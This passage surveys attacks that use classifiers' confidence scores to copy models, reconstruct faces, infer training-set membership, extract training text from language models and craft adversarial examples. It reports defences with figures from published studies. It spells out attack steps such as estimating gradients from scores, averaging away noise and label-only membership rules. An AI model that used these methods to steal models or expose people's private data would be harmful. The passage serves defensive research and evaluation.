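Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so the blend works almost like a switch. With a threshold τ of 0.7, an input with a top probability of 0.71 gets the model's real output, and one with 0.69 gets the false output. They also train the original model to give low top probabilities on unrelated pictures, which makes attackers' inputs easier to tell apart from those of normal users.

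The switch can still go wrong for honest customers. An ordinary but ambiguous input with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 falls below the threshold, so the customer gets misinformation when an accurate measure of uncertainty would have been most useful.

Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40 per cent while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5 per cent. They also compared it with prediction poisoning on a collection of flower pictures with 17 classes. When both defended services were about 91 per cent accurate, the copy was 63.6 per cent accurate under prediction poisoning and 14.3 per cent accurate under Adaptive Misinformation. The undefended original was 98.2 per cent accurate, so the defences in this comparison reduced accuracy for honest users by about seven percentage points, far more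 than in the first result.

One reason for the gap is that poisoned probabilities still resemble the true ones, while the second model's false answers are unrelated to them. Even when Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the poisoning until nearly every label the service returned was wrong, copies of the flower classifier and of a digit classifier were right about half the time.

But the defence depends on the attacker lacking suitable inputs. Mazeika and colleagues tested it against attackers who had suitable pictures. On CIFAR-10, with one percentage point of extra error for customers, it raised the copy's error only from 9.0 to 10.4 per cent. On a collection of 200 bird species, it raised the error much more, from 40.3 to 53.8 per cent. A service can't easily know in advance which of these cases it is in.

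### Attackers who discard the scores or restore them

Mazeika and colleagues also tested gradient redirection against attackers who kept only the labels and had only unsuitable pictures. In most settings, copies trained on labels were worse than copies trained on the distorted probabilities, although labels did better when the distortion was strong. These attackers did nothing to make up for the information missing from labels.

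*Black-Box Dissector* describes an attacker who uses returned labels to find the runner-up class. The attacker first trains a rough surrogate on labels and uses it to find the part of each picture that supports the winning class, then covers that part and sends the picture again. For example, if a bird is labelled "hummingbird", covering the area that looks like a hummingbird may produce the label "common yellowthroat", which reveals the runner-up. The attacker also covers random parts of other pictures, averages the surrogate's outputs and trains it on the averages as soft labels, which makes it less likely to memorise wrong labels.

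The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries, against prediction poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation. The comparison below includes KnockoffNets, an older attack that trains directly on the service's answers. Both attackers received only labels. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Defence | Original as served | KnockoffNets copy | *Black-Box Dissector* copy |
|---|---|---|---|
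| None | 91.6 | 74.4 | 80.5 |
| Prediction poisoning, limit 0.5 | 91.6 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| Prediction poisoning, limit 0.8 | 89.5 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.7 | 89.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.9 | 85.1 | 55.0 | 74.4 |

Against KnockoffNets, the stronger setting of prediction poisoning lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points for customers and by more than 16 for the copy. Against the newer attack, the copy loses only 1.2 points, less than the customers do. Adaptive Misinformation at its strongest lowers accuracy by a little over 6 points for both. Without the averaging step, the copy's accuracy at that setting falls from 74.4 to 61.8 per cent, so much of the attack's resistance comes from an ordinary technique for handling mislabelled data. The test covers only one collection of pictures, and neither defence was designed to counter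 this attack.

An attacker can also try to restore the clean probabilities. If they can guess how the service distorts its answers, they can apply the same distortion to the outputs of their own models, where they know the clean values, and train another model to undo it. Ullah and Khojasteh cite D-DAE (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) as a learned recovery attack that can reverse defences that always apply the same transformation.

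ModelGuard, a defence that Tang, Dai and colleagues published in 2024, takes an information-theoretic approach. Such an approach is appealing against adaptive attackers because no calculation on the returned numbers can add information about the clean ones. If the service limits how much the altered probabilities reveal, the limit applies to every recovery method, including those not yet invented. An attacker can still use whatever information remains, and Ullah and Khojasteh count ModelGuard among the defences that trade usefulness to customers for protection.

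### ADS-C: distorting the scores without changing the label

Ullah and Khojasteh say their own defence, ADS-C, never changes the winning label. It adapts antidistillation sampling, a method other researchers designed to protect text generated by language models.

The service keeps a small stand-in for the attacker's surrogate and measures how far the stand-in disagrees with the original on a set of held-back examples. It then makes two copies of the stand-in, one with its weights moved a small distance ε in the direction that makes this disagreement worse (θ₊), and one with its weights moved the same distance the other way (θ₋). For each query, the service compares how probable the two copies find each class *y*:

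$$\hat\Delta(y \mid x) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x; \theta_+) - \log p(y \mid x; \theta_-)}{2\varepsilon}$$

If the worse copy assigns a class a higher probability, training a surrogate to favour that class should make the surrogate worse. The service therefore adds λΔ̂ to the log probabilities, where λ sets the strength of the distortion, and applies the softmax again.

Used in this way, the distortion harmed the original more than the copy. On CIFAR-100 with λ = 0.5, the original lost 12.2 percentage points of accuracy and the copy lost 5.9. The size of the distortion was almost unrelated to the original's margin, so a distortion that left the label of a confident answer unchanged would change the label of a close one. At this setting, it changed 26.1 per cent of the labels.

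ADS-C fixes this by choosing a separate strength for each input. Let *t* be the winning class, gapⱼ the amount by which its logit exceeds that of class *j*, and *c*ⱼ = Δ̂ⱼ − Δ̂ₜ the rate at which the distortion closes this gap. The strength is

$$\lambda(x) = \min_{j:\,c_j>0} \frac{\mathrm{gap}_j - m}{c_j}$$

but never below zero or above the strength the owner asked for. The constant *m*, which Ullah and Khojasteh set to 0.05, is a small lead that the winner must keep.

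Suppose the logits are again 2, 1 and 0, and Δ̂ is 0 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C. The maximum strength is 0.95/2 = 0.475 for B and 1.95/8 = 0.244 for C, so the service uses 0.244. The logits become 2, 1.49 and 1.95, and the customer receives probabilities of 0.392, 0.235 and 0.373. A still has the highest probability, but C has moved from last to a close second.

With this rule in place, Ullah and Khojasteh could raise the requested strength to 3 without changing any labels. The surrogate's accuracy fell from 47.3 to 30.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, from 81.4 to 51.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 47.8 to 34.5 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Without the rule, doing the same damage would have lowered the service's own accuracy by between 22 and 33 percentage points. Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker, because the same input always gets the same distorted answer.

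The attacker can still use the labels, which ADS-C guarantees are the same as the original model's. A surrogate trained on them reached 47.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 81.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, about the same as one trained on clean probabilities, so the defence barely hinders an attacker who knows about it. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that ADS-C removes the advantage of soft labels, but soft labels gave hardly any advantage in these tests. Returning only labels would have protected the model just as well against this attacker.

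Ullah and Khojasteh also consider only labels when they claim that the defence has no downside at all. In the example, the defence lowers A's probability from 0.665 to 0.392, which matters to any customer who relies on a confidence threshold. They acknowledge that the defence harms anyone who uses the full probabilities, and say that the honest customer of a classifier reads the label. If that were true of all customers, there would be little reason to return probabilities.

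They also tried breaking the guarantee on purpose. If the service ignores the limit on 10 per cent of inputs, the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 surrogate trained on labels falls to 38.5 per cent, because some of the labels are now wrong. The attacker loses about 8.5 percentage points, only slightly more than the 6.4 the service loses. They leave for future work an attack that estimates the distortion and subtracts it.

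### Caliber: adding a measured amount of noise

Caliber, the design by Wang and colleagues, adds random noise to the logits rather than trying to steer the surrogate. The noise is drawn separately for each class from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The service adds it only for accounts that a separate detector has flagged as possible copiers. Wang and colleagues accept that the detector will sometimes be wrong, but argue that noisy answers harm a wrongly flagged customer less than a ban would.

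The same noise affects different models very differently. On CIFAR-100, bringing accuracy down to about 50 per cent took noise with a standard deviation of 2.50 for one small network and 4.11 for another whose logits were further apart. Caliber therefore measures the noise against *S*, the model's median margin in logits between the first and second classes:

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

The ratio *v* is the normalised intensity. Suppose *S* is 2 and *v* is 0.5, so that σ² is 2. For an input with a margin of 2, the runner-up overtakes the winner when the difference between their two noise values exceeds 2. That difference has a standard deviation of 2, so this happens about 16 per cent of the time. Inputs with smaller margins change labels more often.

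The owner chooses how accurate the service should be for a flagged account, and Caliber works out the noise from a curve fitted to the model's answers on test data. Wang and colleagues write the curve as

$$\tilde A(v) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+(v/v_{50})^p}$$

where *Ã* runs from 1 for the clean model's accuracy to 0 for guessing, and *c*, *v*₅₀ and *p* are fitted constants. Across more than thirty combinations of model and data, the resulting accuracy was on average within about 1 per cent of the target.

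If the service draws fresh noise for each reply, an attacker can average it away by repeating the query. The mean of *M* replies has a normalised intensity of *v*/*M*. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the replies has a smaller worst-case error. To bring the intensity down to a usable level *v*use, the attacker therefore needs

$$M \ge \frac{v}{v_{\text{use}}}$$

With *v* = 0.5 and *v*use = 0.05, each input takes 10 queries. In the example with *S* = 2, averaging ten replies cuts the variance from 2 to 0.2, and the chance that the runner-up overtakes the top class on a median input from 16 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

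The service can make the noise depend only on the input, so that the same picture always gets the same noisy answer and an attacker can't remove the noise by repeating the query and averaging the results. Wang and colleagues tested noise with and without this change on a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding enough to leave it 75 per cent of its clean accuracy. Without any defence, the surrogate in this test reached 60.5 per cent.

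| Queries per input | Surrogate accuracy, fresh noise | Surrogate accuracy, noise fixed by the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | not tested |
| 4 | 56.9% | not tested |
| 8 | 59.2% | not tested |
| 16 | 60.4% | 50.3% |

(The two entries in the last column are a single measurement, since sixteen identical replies contain no more than one.)

When the defence added fresh noise to each response, sixteen queries per input were enough to undo it. How much this hinders an attacker depends on the price per query. The attacker in this experiment had 25,000 pictures, and at Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, sending each one sixteen times would have cost $40 instead of $2.50. Wang and colleagues recommend combining Caliber with limits on the number of queries.

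Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed noise has a weakness of its own. A slightly altered picture counts as a new input and gets new noise, although the original model's clean logits for it are almost the same. An attacker can therefore average over near-duplicates instead of exact repeats. This takes at least as many queries, plus the work of making the variants, which for pictures may mean changing only a few pixels. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well it works.

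A service that returns only labels can add noise to the probabilities before choosing a label, so that some of the labels are wrong. In one test, this reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 44.9 per cent, but it rose to 56.0 per cent when the attacker sent each query 64 times and kept the most common label. Flagged customers suffer more when the service returns only labels, because it has no lower probabilities to distort and can add noise only by giving wrong answers.

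Wang and colleagues state that their bound applies to recovering the clean scores of one input, not to extracting the model. A surrogate learns from many different inputs, and errors on similar pictures partly cancel out in training even if the attacker never repeats a query. Their main experiment on CIFAR-100 shows the effect. The noise cut the service's accuracy from 64.0 to 47.2 per cent, but three surrogates trained on one noisy answer per picture were all more accurate than the service, at 49.3 to 51.5 per cent. They were still 9 to 11 percentage points worse than surrogates trained on clean scores, but that gap is a measurement from one set of experiments. It is still not known how many queries an attacker must make to extract a model protected in this way.

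## Recovering faces and training-set membership from confidence scores

Confidence scores can also expose a model's training data, because they depend on it. An attacker can use a face classifier's scores to produce a likeness of a person whose photographs it was trained on, or use a medical classifier's scores to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training set.

### Producing a face from a name

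*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) demonstrates an attack on face classifiers that return a score for each person they can recognise. The attacker knows the name of one of these people but has no picture of them. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the score for that name.

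If *p*ₜ(*x*) is the score for name *t* on image *x*, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda \nabla c(x), \qquad c(x) = 1 - p_t(x)$$

The gradient ∇*c* measures how fast the cost *c* changes as each pixel gets brighter. Fredrikson and colleagues set the step size λ to 0.1 and allowed up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if 100 steps brought no improvement.

An attacker who has downloaded the model can calculate the gradient directly, but anyone else has to estimate it from the scores. Suppose the score for a name is 0.3000. Brightening one pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the score to 0.3002, and darkening it by the same amount lowers the score to 0.2998. The score therefore rises by 0.02 per unit of brightness, so with a step size of 0.1 the attacker brightens the pixel by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Each pixel takes two queries, and the pictures in this study had about 10,300 pixels,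 so a single step takes about 20,600 queries.

Fredrikson and colleagues trained classifiers on seven photographs of each of 40 people. They showed paid workers each reconstructed face alongside five real photographs and asked them to pick out the same person or say that the person was missing. For the simplest classifier, a softmax regression with no hidden layers, workers answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. When the person was in one of the five photographs, workers identified them up to 87 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right just under 20 per cent of the time. Faces reconstructed from two networks with hidden layers were fainter and blurrier, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

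Those faces were recovered using gradients calculated inside the model. When the gradients were approximated from confidence scores alone, the softmax regression produced images that looked identical to those, in about a minute each. For the other two models, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that each face would take 50 to 80 days.

Rounding the scores stopped this attack. If the service in the example rounds to the nearest 0.05, all three replies are 0.30 and the slope appears to be zero. In the softmax regression experiment, the attack produced no recognisable face when scores were rounded to 0.05, and no image at all when they were rounded to 0.1.

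But Fredrikson and colleagues had not tested an attacker who adapts to the rounding. Such an attacker could brighten a whole region at once, so that the rounded score changes. A better option for this classifier is to copy it first. About 10,300 unrounded replies are enough to solve for the differences between the classes' weights, much as in the attack on Amazon's logistic regressions. That is half the number of queries needed for one step of the black-box attack, and the attacker can then calculate gradients on the copy without further queries. Rounding slows this copying but doesn't prevent it.

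### What inversion recovers

The reconstructed face is a typical image of a class, not one of the seven photographs. The search brightens the pixels that count more towards this name than towards the others, so the result is closer to a composite of the person's distinguishing features. The likeness is good because each class contains a single person, photographed in much the same way each time. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried inversion on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as birds and trucks. The results were unrecognisable to humans, and the best vaguely resembled an average truck.

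Inversion can also infer a missing answer in a record. Fredrikson and colleagues used decision trees on BigML that predicted people's habits from surveys, and tried to infer whether a respondent had admitted to an affair or to watching pornography. An earlier method that used only predictions would have wrongly concluded that someone watched pornography almost 60 per cent of the time. BigML also published how many training records followed each path through a downloadable tree, and a method using those counts produced no false positives for people in the training data. Withholding scores may not help much, because *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* presents an attack that needs only labels and is as effective as the same researchers' attack on confidence scores.

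Shokri and colleagues doubt that inferences like these are always a breach of privacy by the model. If a drug's correct dose depends on a gene, anyone who knows a patient's dose can guess the gene, even if that patient never gave the researchers any data. No training method could prevent that without making the model useless. The survey result partly answers this objection, because the method using counts was much less precise for people outside the training set, so it revealed something about the respondents in particular.

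Changing pixels one by one works badly on deep networks trained on colour photographs. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that instead uses a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs, then searches for the list of numbers whose picture scores highest for the target. Every candidate looks like a face, and the attacker has far fewer numbers to adjust than there are pixels.

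*Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work up to April 2026, describes most later attacks on image classifiers as variations on this approach. Black-box versions estimate the gradient or use trial-and-error search, and some need only labels. Another family of attacks trains a second network to turn score vectors back into images. Researchers have also extended inversion to language models, where the target may be a hidden prompt. The generator makes the results harder to judge because it will produce a convincing face whatever the scores are, so a sharp picture is evidence of a leak only if it resembles the person more than other faces do.

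### Telling whether a record was in the training set

In membership inference, the attacker already has a whole record, such as a patient's, and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. If every patient in the training set has the same disease, membership reveals the patient's diagnosis. The attack works because many models give higher confidence scores on records they were trained on. A classifier might give the right class a probability of 0.98 for a training record and 0.70 for a similar new one.

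The attacker has to learn how a model's scores differ between records it was trained on and other records, without knowing any of the target's training records. Shokri and colleagues did this with shadow models, which imitate the target but have training sets the attacker chose. The attacker collects similar data and trains several shadow models on parts of it, ideally through the same commercial service. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records and with records left out of its training, and labels the resulting large collection of score vectors "in" or "out". An ordinary classifier trained on this collection can then use the target's scores to predict whether the target was trained on a given record.

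In one experiment, the target models sorted shoppers into 100 styles according to which of 600 products they had bought. Half the records in the test came from the training set, so guessing would be right half the time. The attack's precision was the share of records it marked as training records that really were. Median precision across the classes was 94 per cent against a model trained on Google's service and 74 per cent against one trained on Amazon's with default settings. In both cases the attack found nearly all the training records. On records of Texas hospital stays, precision was above 70 per cent for half of the 100 medical procedures and above 85 per cent for more than 20 of them.

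The leak depended heavily on overfitting, which means fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers. Google's shopping models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate on their own training records, but they did worse on new records as the number of classes grew:

| Shopping styles | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 55.0% |
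| 20 | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 65.9% | 93.5% |

Overfitting isn't the whole explanation. One Amazon model had a larger gap between old and new records than Google's and still leaked less.

An attacker who has no data similar to the training set can use the target's scores to generate some. They start with a random record and keep the changes that raise the score for a chosen class. This took 156 queries per record on average, and the resulting attack on Google's model had a precision of 89.6 per cent, though it found only about half the training records. A simpler attack marks every record above some confidence threshold as a training record. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), this is nearly as accurate as using a neural network trained on shadow models.

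Shokri and colleagues then tried several defences on models they had trained themselves. The figures are the percentage of records the attack classified correctly:

| Defence | Shopping | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 83 |
| Top three scores only | 92 | 83 |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 89 | 81 |
| Label only | 66 | 73 |
| Regularised training | 77 | 66 |

Rounding the confidence scores to one decimal place ruined the face reconstruction but barely affected membership inference. Reconstructing a face depends on tiny changes in a score, while inferring membership only requires distinguishing a high score from a lower one.

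Regularisation penalises large weights during training, which discourages a model from fitting individual records too closely. At the setting in the table, it also improved the shopping model's accuracy on new records from 66 to 72 per cent. A much stronger penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53 per cent, little better than guessing, but lowered the model's accuracy to 63 per cent.

An attacker can infer training-set membership even from predicted labels alone if the model is more accurate on its training records than on new ones. Suppose a model labels all its training records correctly but only 66 per cent of new ones. An attacker who knows the correct labels can guess that a record was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly. This guess is right for all the training records and for the 34 per cent of new records that the model mislabels, or 67 per cent overall if there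 are equal numbers of each.

### MemGuard: making the attacker guess

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) alters a model's scores without changing the model. The attacker's membership detector is itself a classifier, so a small, carefully chosen change to the scores it receives can fool it. As in prediction poisoning, the service uses a stand-in for the attacker's model, here a detector that it trains itself.

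For each query, the service searches for altered scores at which its own detector is undecided between "in" and "out". The altered scores must still add up to one and must leave the winning label unchanged. If **s** is the honest vector and **r** the change, the service applies the change with probability

$$p = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\|\mathbf{r}\|_1},\, 1\right)$$

where ε is the average total change the owner is willing to accept. When the honest scores already leave the detector closer to undecided, the service makes no change.

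Suppose the original scores are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, and the search finds 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The total change is 0.76. With ε = 0.5, the service returns the altered scores with probability 0.66. If it made a new random draw for each query, an attacker could send the same record 100 times, get one answer about 66 times and the other about 34, and work out from the formula that the more common answer was the altered one. MemGuard therefore uses the same draw every time it receives a given record. It also rounds the record's features before making the draw, so that a slightly edited copy gets the same draw. Caliber's fixed noise lacks this protection against near-duplicates.

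Jia and colleagues tested the defence on location histories, the Texas hospital records and images of tissue from cancer patients. On the location data, attacks were right between 65 and 81 per cent of the time without the defence. Changing the scores by an average total of about 0.8 made all the attacks no better than guessing, including two adapted to MemGuard, one that trained the detector on altered scores and one that rounded the scores to one decimal. But a change of 0.8 moves 40 per cent of the probability from some classes to others, which leaves the scores of little use to customers.

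Neither adapted attack ignored the scores altogether. MemGuard guarantees that the labels stay the same, so the rule of marking every correctly labelled record as a training record works exactly as well as before. Jia and colleagues' accuracy figures are enough to calculate how well that is:

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Undefended neural network attack | Correct-label rule |
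|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 100% | 60.3% | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Texas hospitals | 99.98% | 51.6% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Tissue images | 99.0% | 72.0% | 62.9% | 63.5% |

On two of the three data sets, the rule does slightly better than the neural network did on undefended scores. MemGuard can't affect the rule's performance at any budget.

### Measuring confidence by adding noise

The correct-label rule treats all correctly labelled records alike. An attacker can do better by measuring how easily each label changes when the record is altered. *OSLO* (2024) describes the usual methods: send slightly transformed versions of the record, add random noise until the label changes, or search for the smallest change that flips it. If a record keeps its label under larger changes, the model is probably more confident about it, so the record is more likely to come from the training set.

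The logistic regression with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 shows why this works. It gives the input (1, 0) a probability of 0.924 and the input (0, 0) a probability of 0.622, and both get the same label. Suppose the attacker sends 1,000 copies of each, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features. About 987 copies of the first input keep their label, compared with about 673 of the second. The counts rank the two inputs in the same order as the hidden probabilities, so the attacker can apply a threshold to the count instead of the score, but this takes 1,000 queries per input instead of one.

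*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that MemGuard stopped attacks that used confidence scores, but label-only attacks were nearly as accurate as they were without the defence. The paper concludes that hiding or distorting scores is not a viable defence against membership inference, and that rounding scores, returning fewer of them and later methods that smooth the score vector would probably fail too.

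The remaining defences change how the model is trained. Besides regularisation, the main option is differential privacy, which adds randomness during training so that no single record can have much effect on the finished model. This limits membership inference whatever the service returns, but it often makes the model considerably less accurate.

### Training text in language models

Language models can leak their training data more directly, by writing it out. Liu and colleagues proved that a low risk of membership inference doesn't rule this out. Membership inference depends on how much training on a passage raised the model's probability of producing it, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training.

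Differential privacy makes the distinction exact. Let *p*₀ be the probability of producing a passage from general knowledge of the language, and *p*₁ the probability after training on it. Leaving out a small correction, a guarantee of strength ε means that

$$p_1 \le \frac{e^\epsilon}{e^\epsilon - 1 + 1/p_0}$$

With ε = 1, a passage's probability can rise from one in a million to only about 2.7 in a million, but a well-known passage's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.73. Someone testing the well-known passage for membership would see little change, yet anyone who asked for it would probably get it. Conversely, a passage whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has become 10,000 times more likely, which is easy to detect, but obtaining it would still take about 100 million attempts.

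Liu and colleagues propose measuring the risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. A service has (*l*, *b*)-inextractability if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of *l* tokens. If *p** is the probability of obtaining the easiest such passage in one attempt, then *b* = −log₂ *p**.

To estimate *p**, they run the model over the protected text and note the rank of each correct token. At any temperature, a token ranked third has a probability of at most one third, because the two tokens ahead of it are at least as likely. Multiplying these limits gives an upper limit on the probability of the whole passage. If five tokens have ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, that limit is 1/8, so *b* is 3 and the passage takes at least eight queries on average. If every token ranks first, *b* is 0, and an attacker who always takes the most likely token gets the passage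 on the first attempt.

Measurements with fixed sampling settings can miss much of this risk. Under one standard measurement, which samples only from the 40 most likely tokens, about 1.5 per cent of passages were extractable from the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Even 100,000 attempts did not raise that figure, because this method can never produce a passage containing a token ranked below fortieth.

Liu and colleagues also tested defences, using text from books. At *b* = 32, or about 4.3 billion queries, 20 per cent of passages were extractable from the original Llama model. Training the model to follow instructions and then to avoid repeating its training text reduced that share to 0.4 per cent, and adding limits on the interface reduced it to 0.03 per cent. In a separate test on emails, differential privacy reduced extraction, but strengthening the guarantee reduced it little further, especially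 for passages of only ten tokens.

The estimate is conservative in assuming an attacker who already knows the passage and picks the best settings for every token. It is less conservative about prompts. Liu and colleagues use the text that comes before the passage, which worked best in their tests, but they don't prove that no other prompt would work better. The guaranteed minimum number of queries also falls as the number of protected passages grows, because an attacker may accept any of them. If a million passages each take at least 4.3 billion queries, the guaranteed minimum for obtaining one of them is about 4,300.

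## Fooling an image classifier by watching its scores

An attacker can also use confidence scores to find an input that the model gets wrong. In image classification, such an input, called an adversarial example, is usually an ordinary picture with changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker decides in advance how far any pixel may change, commonly by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

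### Following the margin down

The attack works on the margin, measured here in logits. For a picture *x* of class *y* with logits *z*, it is

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

The margin is positive when the model gives the right label and negative when another class scores higher. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can compute the same margin from their logarithms.

Suppose a picture of class A has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, so A leads B by a margin of 1. The attacker slightly brightens a patch of the picture and sends it again. The logits are now 1.9, 1.1 and 0. The margin has fallen to 0.8, so the attacker keeps the change. A second change raises the margin to 0.9, so the attacker discards it. A third lowers the margin to 0.5. The attacker continues until the margin drops below zero and the label changes to B.

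Attackers have two main ways of choosing the changes. In gradient estimation, they add several faint random patterns *u* to the picture, one at a time, and average the results:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m(x+\mu u_i) - m(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Here μ is the strength of the patterns. If a pattern at strength 0.01 lowers the margin from 1.000 to 0.997, the slope in that direction is −0.3. The average *g* roughly estimates the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and the attacker moves the picture the opposite way. Each step takes dozens of queries, far fewer than testing every pixel separately, as the face reconstructions do.

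Random search keeps any change that lowers the margin, without estimating the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known version, which changes square patches of the picture at random positions. Each patch changes the picture by about as much as the limit allows, and the patches shrink as the search goes on. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, a defence can't stop it merely by making them hard to estimate.

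Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran both kinds of attack on undefended models, with a limit of about 13 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-estimation attack called NES took an average of 347 queries per successful picture, and the Square attack took 115. On ImageNet, NES averaged 1,406 and Square 74. Both attacks succeeded on more than 99 per cent of pictures. *Random Logit Scaling* also reports that label-only attacks need thousands of queries.

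### Adding random noise

Both methods compare margins that may differ only slightly, so random noise can reverse the result. Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.05, and each reply includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who compares one reply from before the change with one from after it will wrongly conclude that the margin rose about 36 per cent of the time.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add the noise to the picture before it reaches the model. They show that the protection depends on how large this noise is compared with the attacker's changes. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) report that even a small amount stops most attacks of this kind and barely reduces the model's accuracy.

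An attacker can repeat each query and average the replies, as with Caliber's fresh noise. In the example, averaging 16 replies per picture cut the error rate from 36 to about 8 per cent. When Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging on a CIFAR-10 model protected by input noise, the Square attack's success rate rose from 57 per cent with one reply per picture to 83 per cent with ten.

One defence multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for each query. A factor of 0.5 turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and a factor of 10 turns them into 20, 10 and 0. The predicted label never changes, but the margin between the classes varies from query to query. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, averaging ten replies raised the attack's success rate only from 36 to 43 per cent.

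Averaging may be the wrong attack to test here, though. The random factor multiplies all the gaps between logits by the same amount, so their ratios stay the same. In the example, the gap between A and B is half the gap between A and C whatever the factor. That ratio reaches zero exactly when B's score equals A's. An attacker who sees all three scores with enough digits could therefore try to lower the ratio instead of the margin, using one query per picture.

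### AAA: reporting a rise where the margin falls

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence, AAA, that uses a calculated distortion instead of noise. The distorted scores resemble the misleading probabilities that spoil a surrogate's training, but they are meant to make a change to the picture that helps the attack look like one that hurts it. AAA reverses the margin only within short intervals, because reversing it everywhere would show customers low confidence on the easiest pictures.

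Let *l* be the true margin and τ the length of an interval. The midpoint of the interval that contains *l* is

$$a = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{l}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Chen and colleagues offer two formulas for the margin that the service should report:

$$l_{\text{linear}} = a - \alpha\,(l - a)$$

$$l_{\text{sine}} = l - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\pi\left(1 - \frac{2(l-a)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

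They set τ to 6, and α to 1 for the linear version and 0.7 for the sine version. The lowest interval then runs from 0 to 6, with its midpoint at 3:

| True margin | Reported, linear | Reported, sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.10 | 5.46 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.64 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| 0.1 | 5.90 | 0.54 |

Under the linear version, an attacker whose picture has a true margin of 6.1 sees a margin of 11.9, because 6.1 belongs to the next interval up. A small change that lowers the true margin to 5.9 drops the reported margin to 0.1, so the attacker accepts it. Within this interval, any further reduction in the true margin raises the reported one and looks like a setback. To leave the interval, the attacker would have to find a single change that takes the true margin from 5.9 to below zero.

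Once the service has a target margin, it adjusts the logits numerically to bring their margin close to that target. The same adjustment moves the top probability towards a well-calibrated value, so the final scores are a compromise between misleading attackers and informing customers. In Chen and colleagues' main test, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average calibration error fell from 3.52 to 2.46 per cent.

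An average can hide large errors in individual scores. If only two classes are plausible, replacing a margin of 11 with the linear formula's 7 lowers the top probability from 0.99998 to 0.9991, which no customer would notice. But replacing a margin of 1 with 5 raises it from 0.73 to 0.993. The calibration term counteracts such errors, but the scores can't fully meet both the margin and calibration targets, because a given margin limits how high the top probability can be.

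The main results below give the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that the model still labelled correctly under the Square attack, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps.

| Defence | No attack | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78 | 39.38 | 0.09 |
| Random input noise | 91.05 | 60.83 | 49.15 |
| Adversarial training | 87.02 | 78.30 | 67.44 |
| AAA, linear | 94.84 | 81.36 | 80.59 |

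Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It was the best earlier defence in the comparison, but it takes a lot of computation and lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by nearly eight percentage points. AAA did not lower accuracy, and it did 13 points better than adversarial training under attack.

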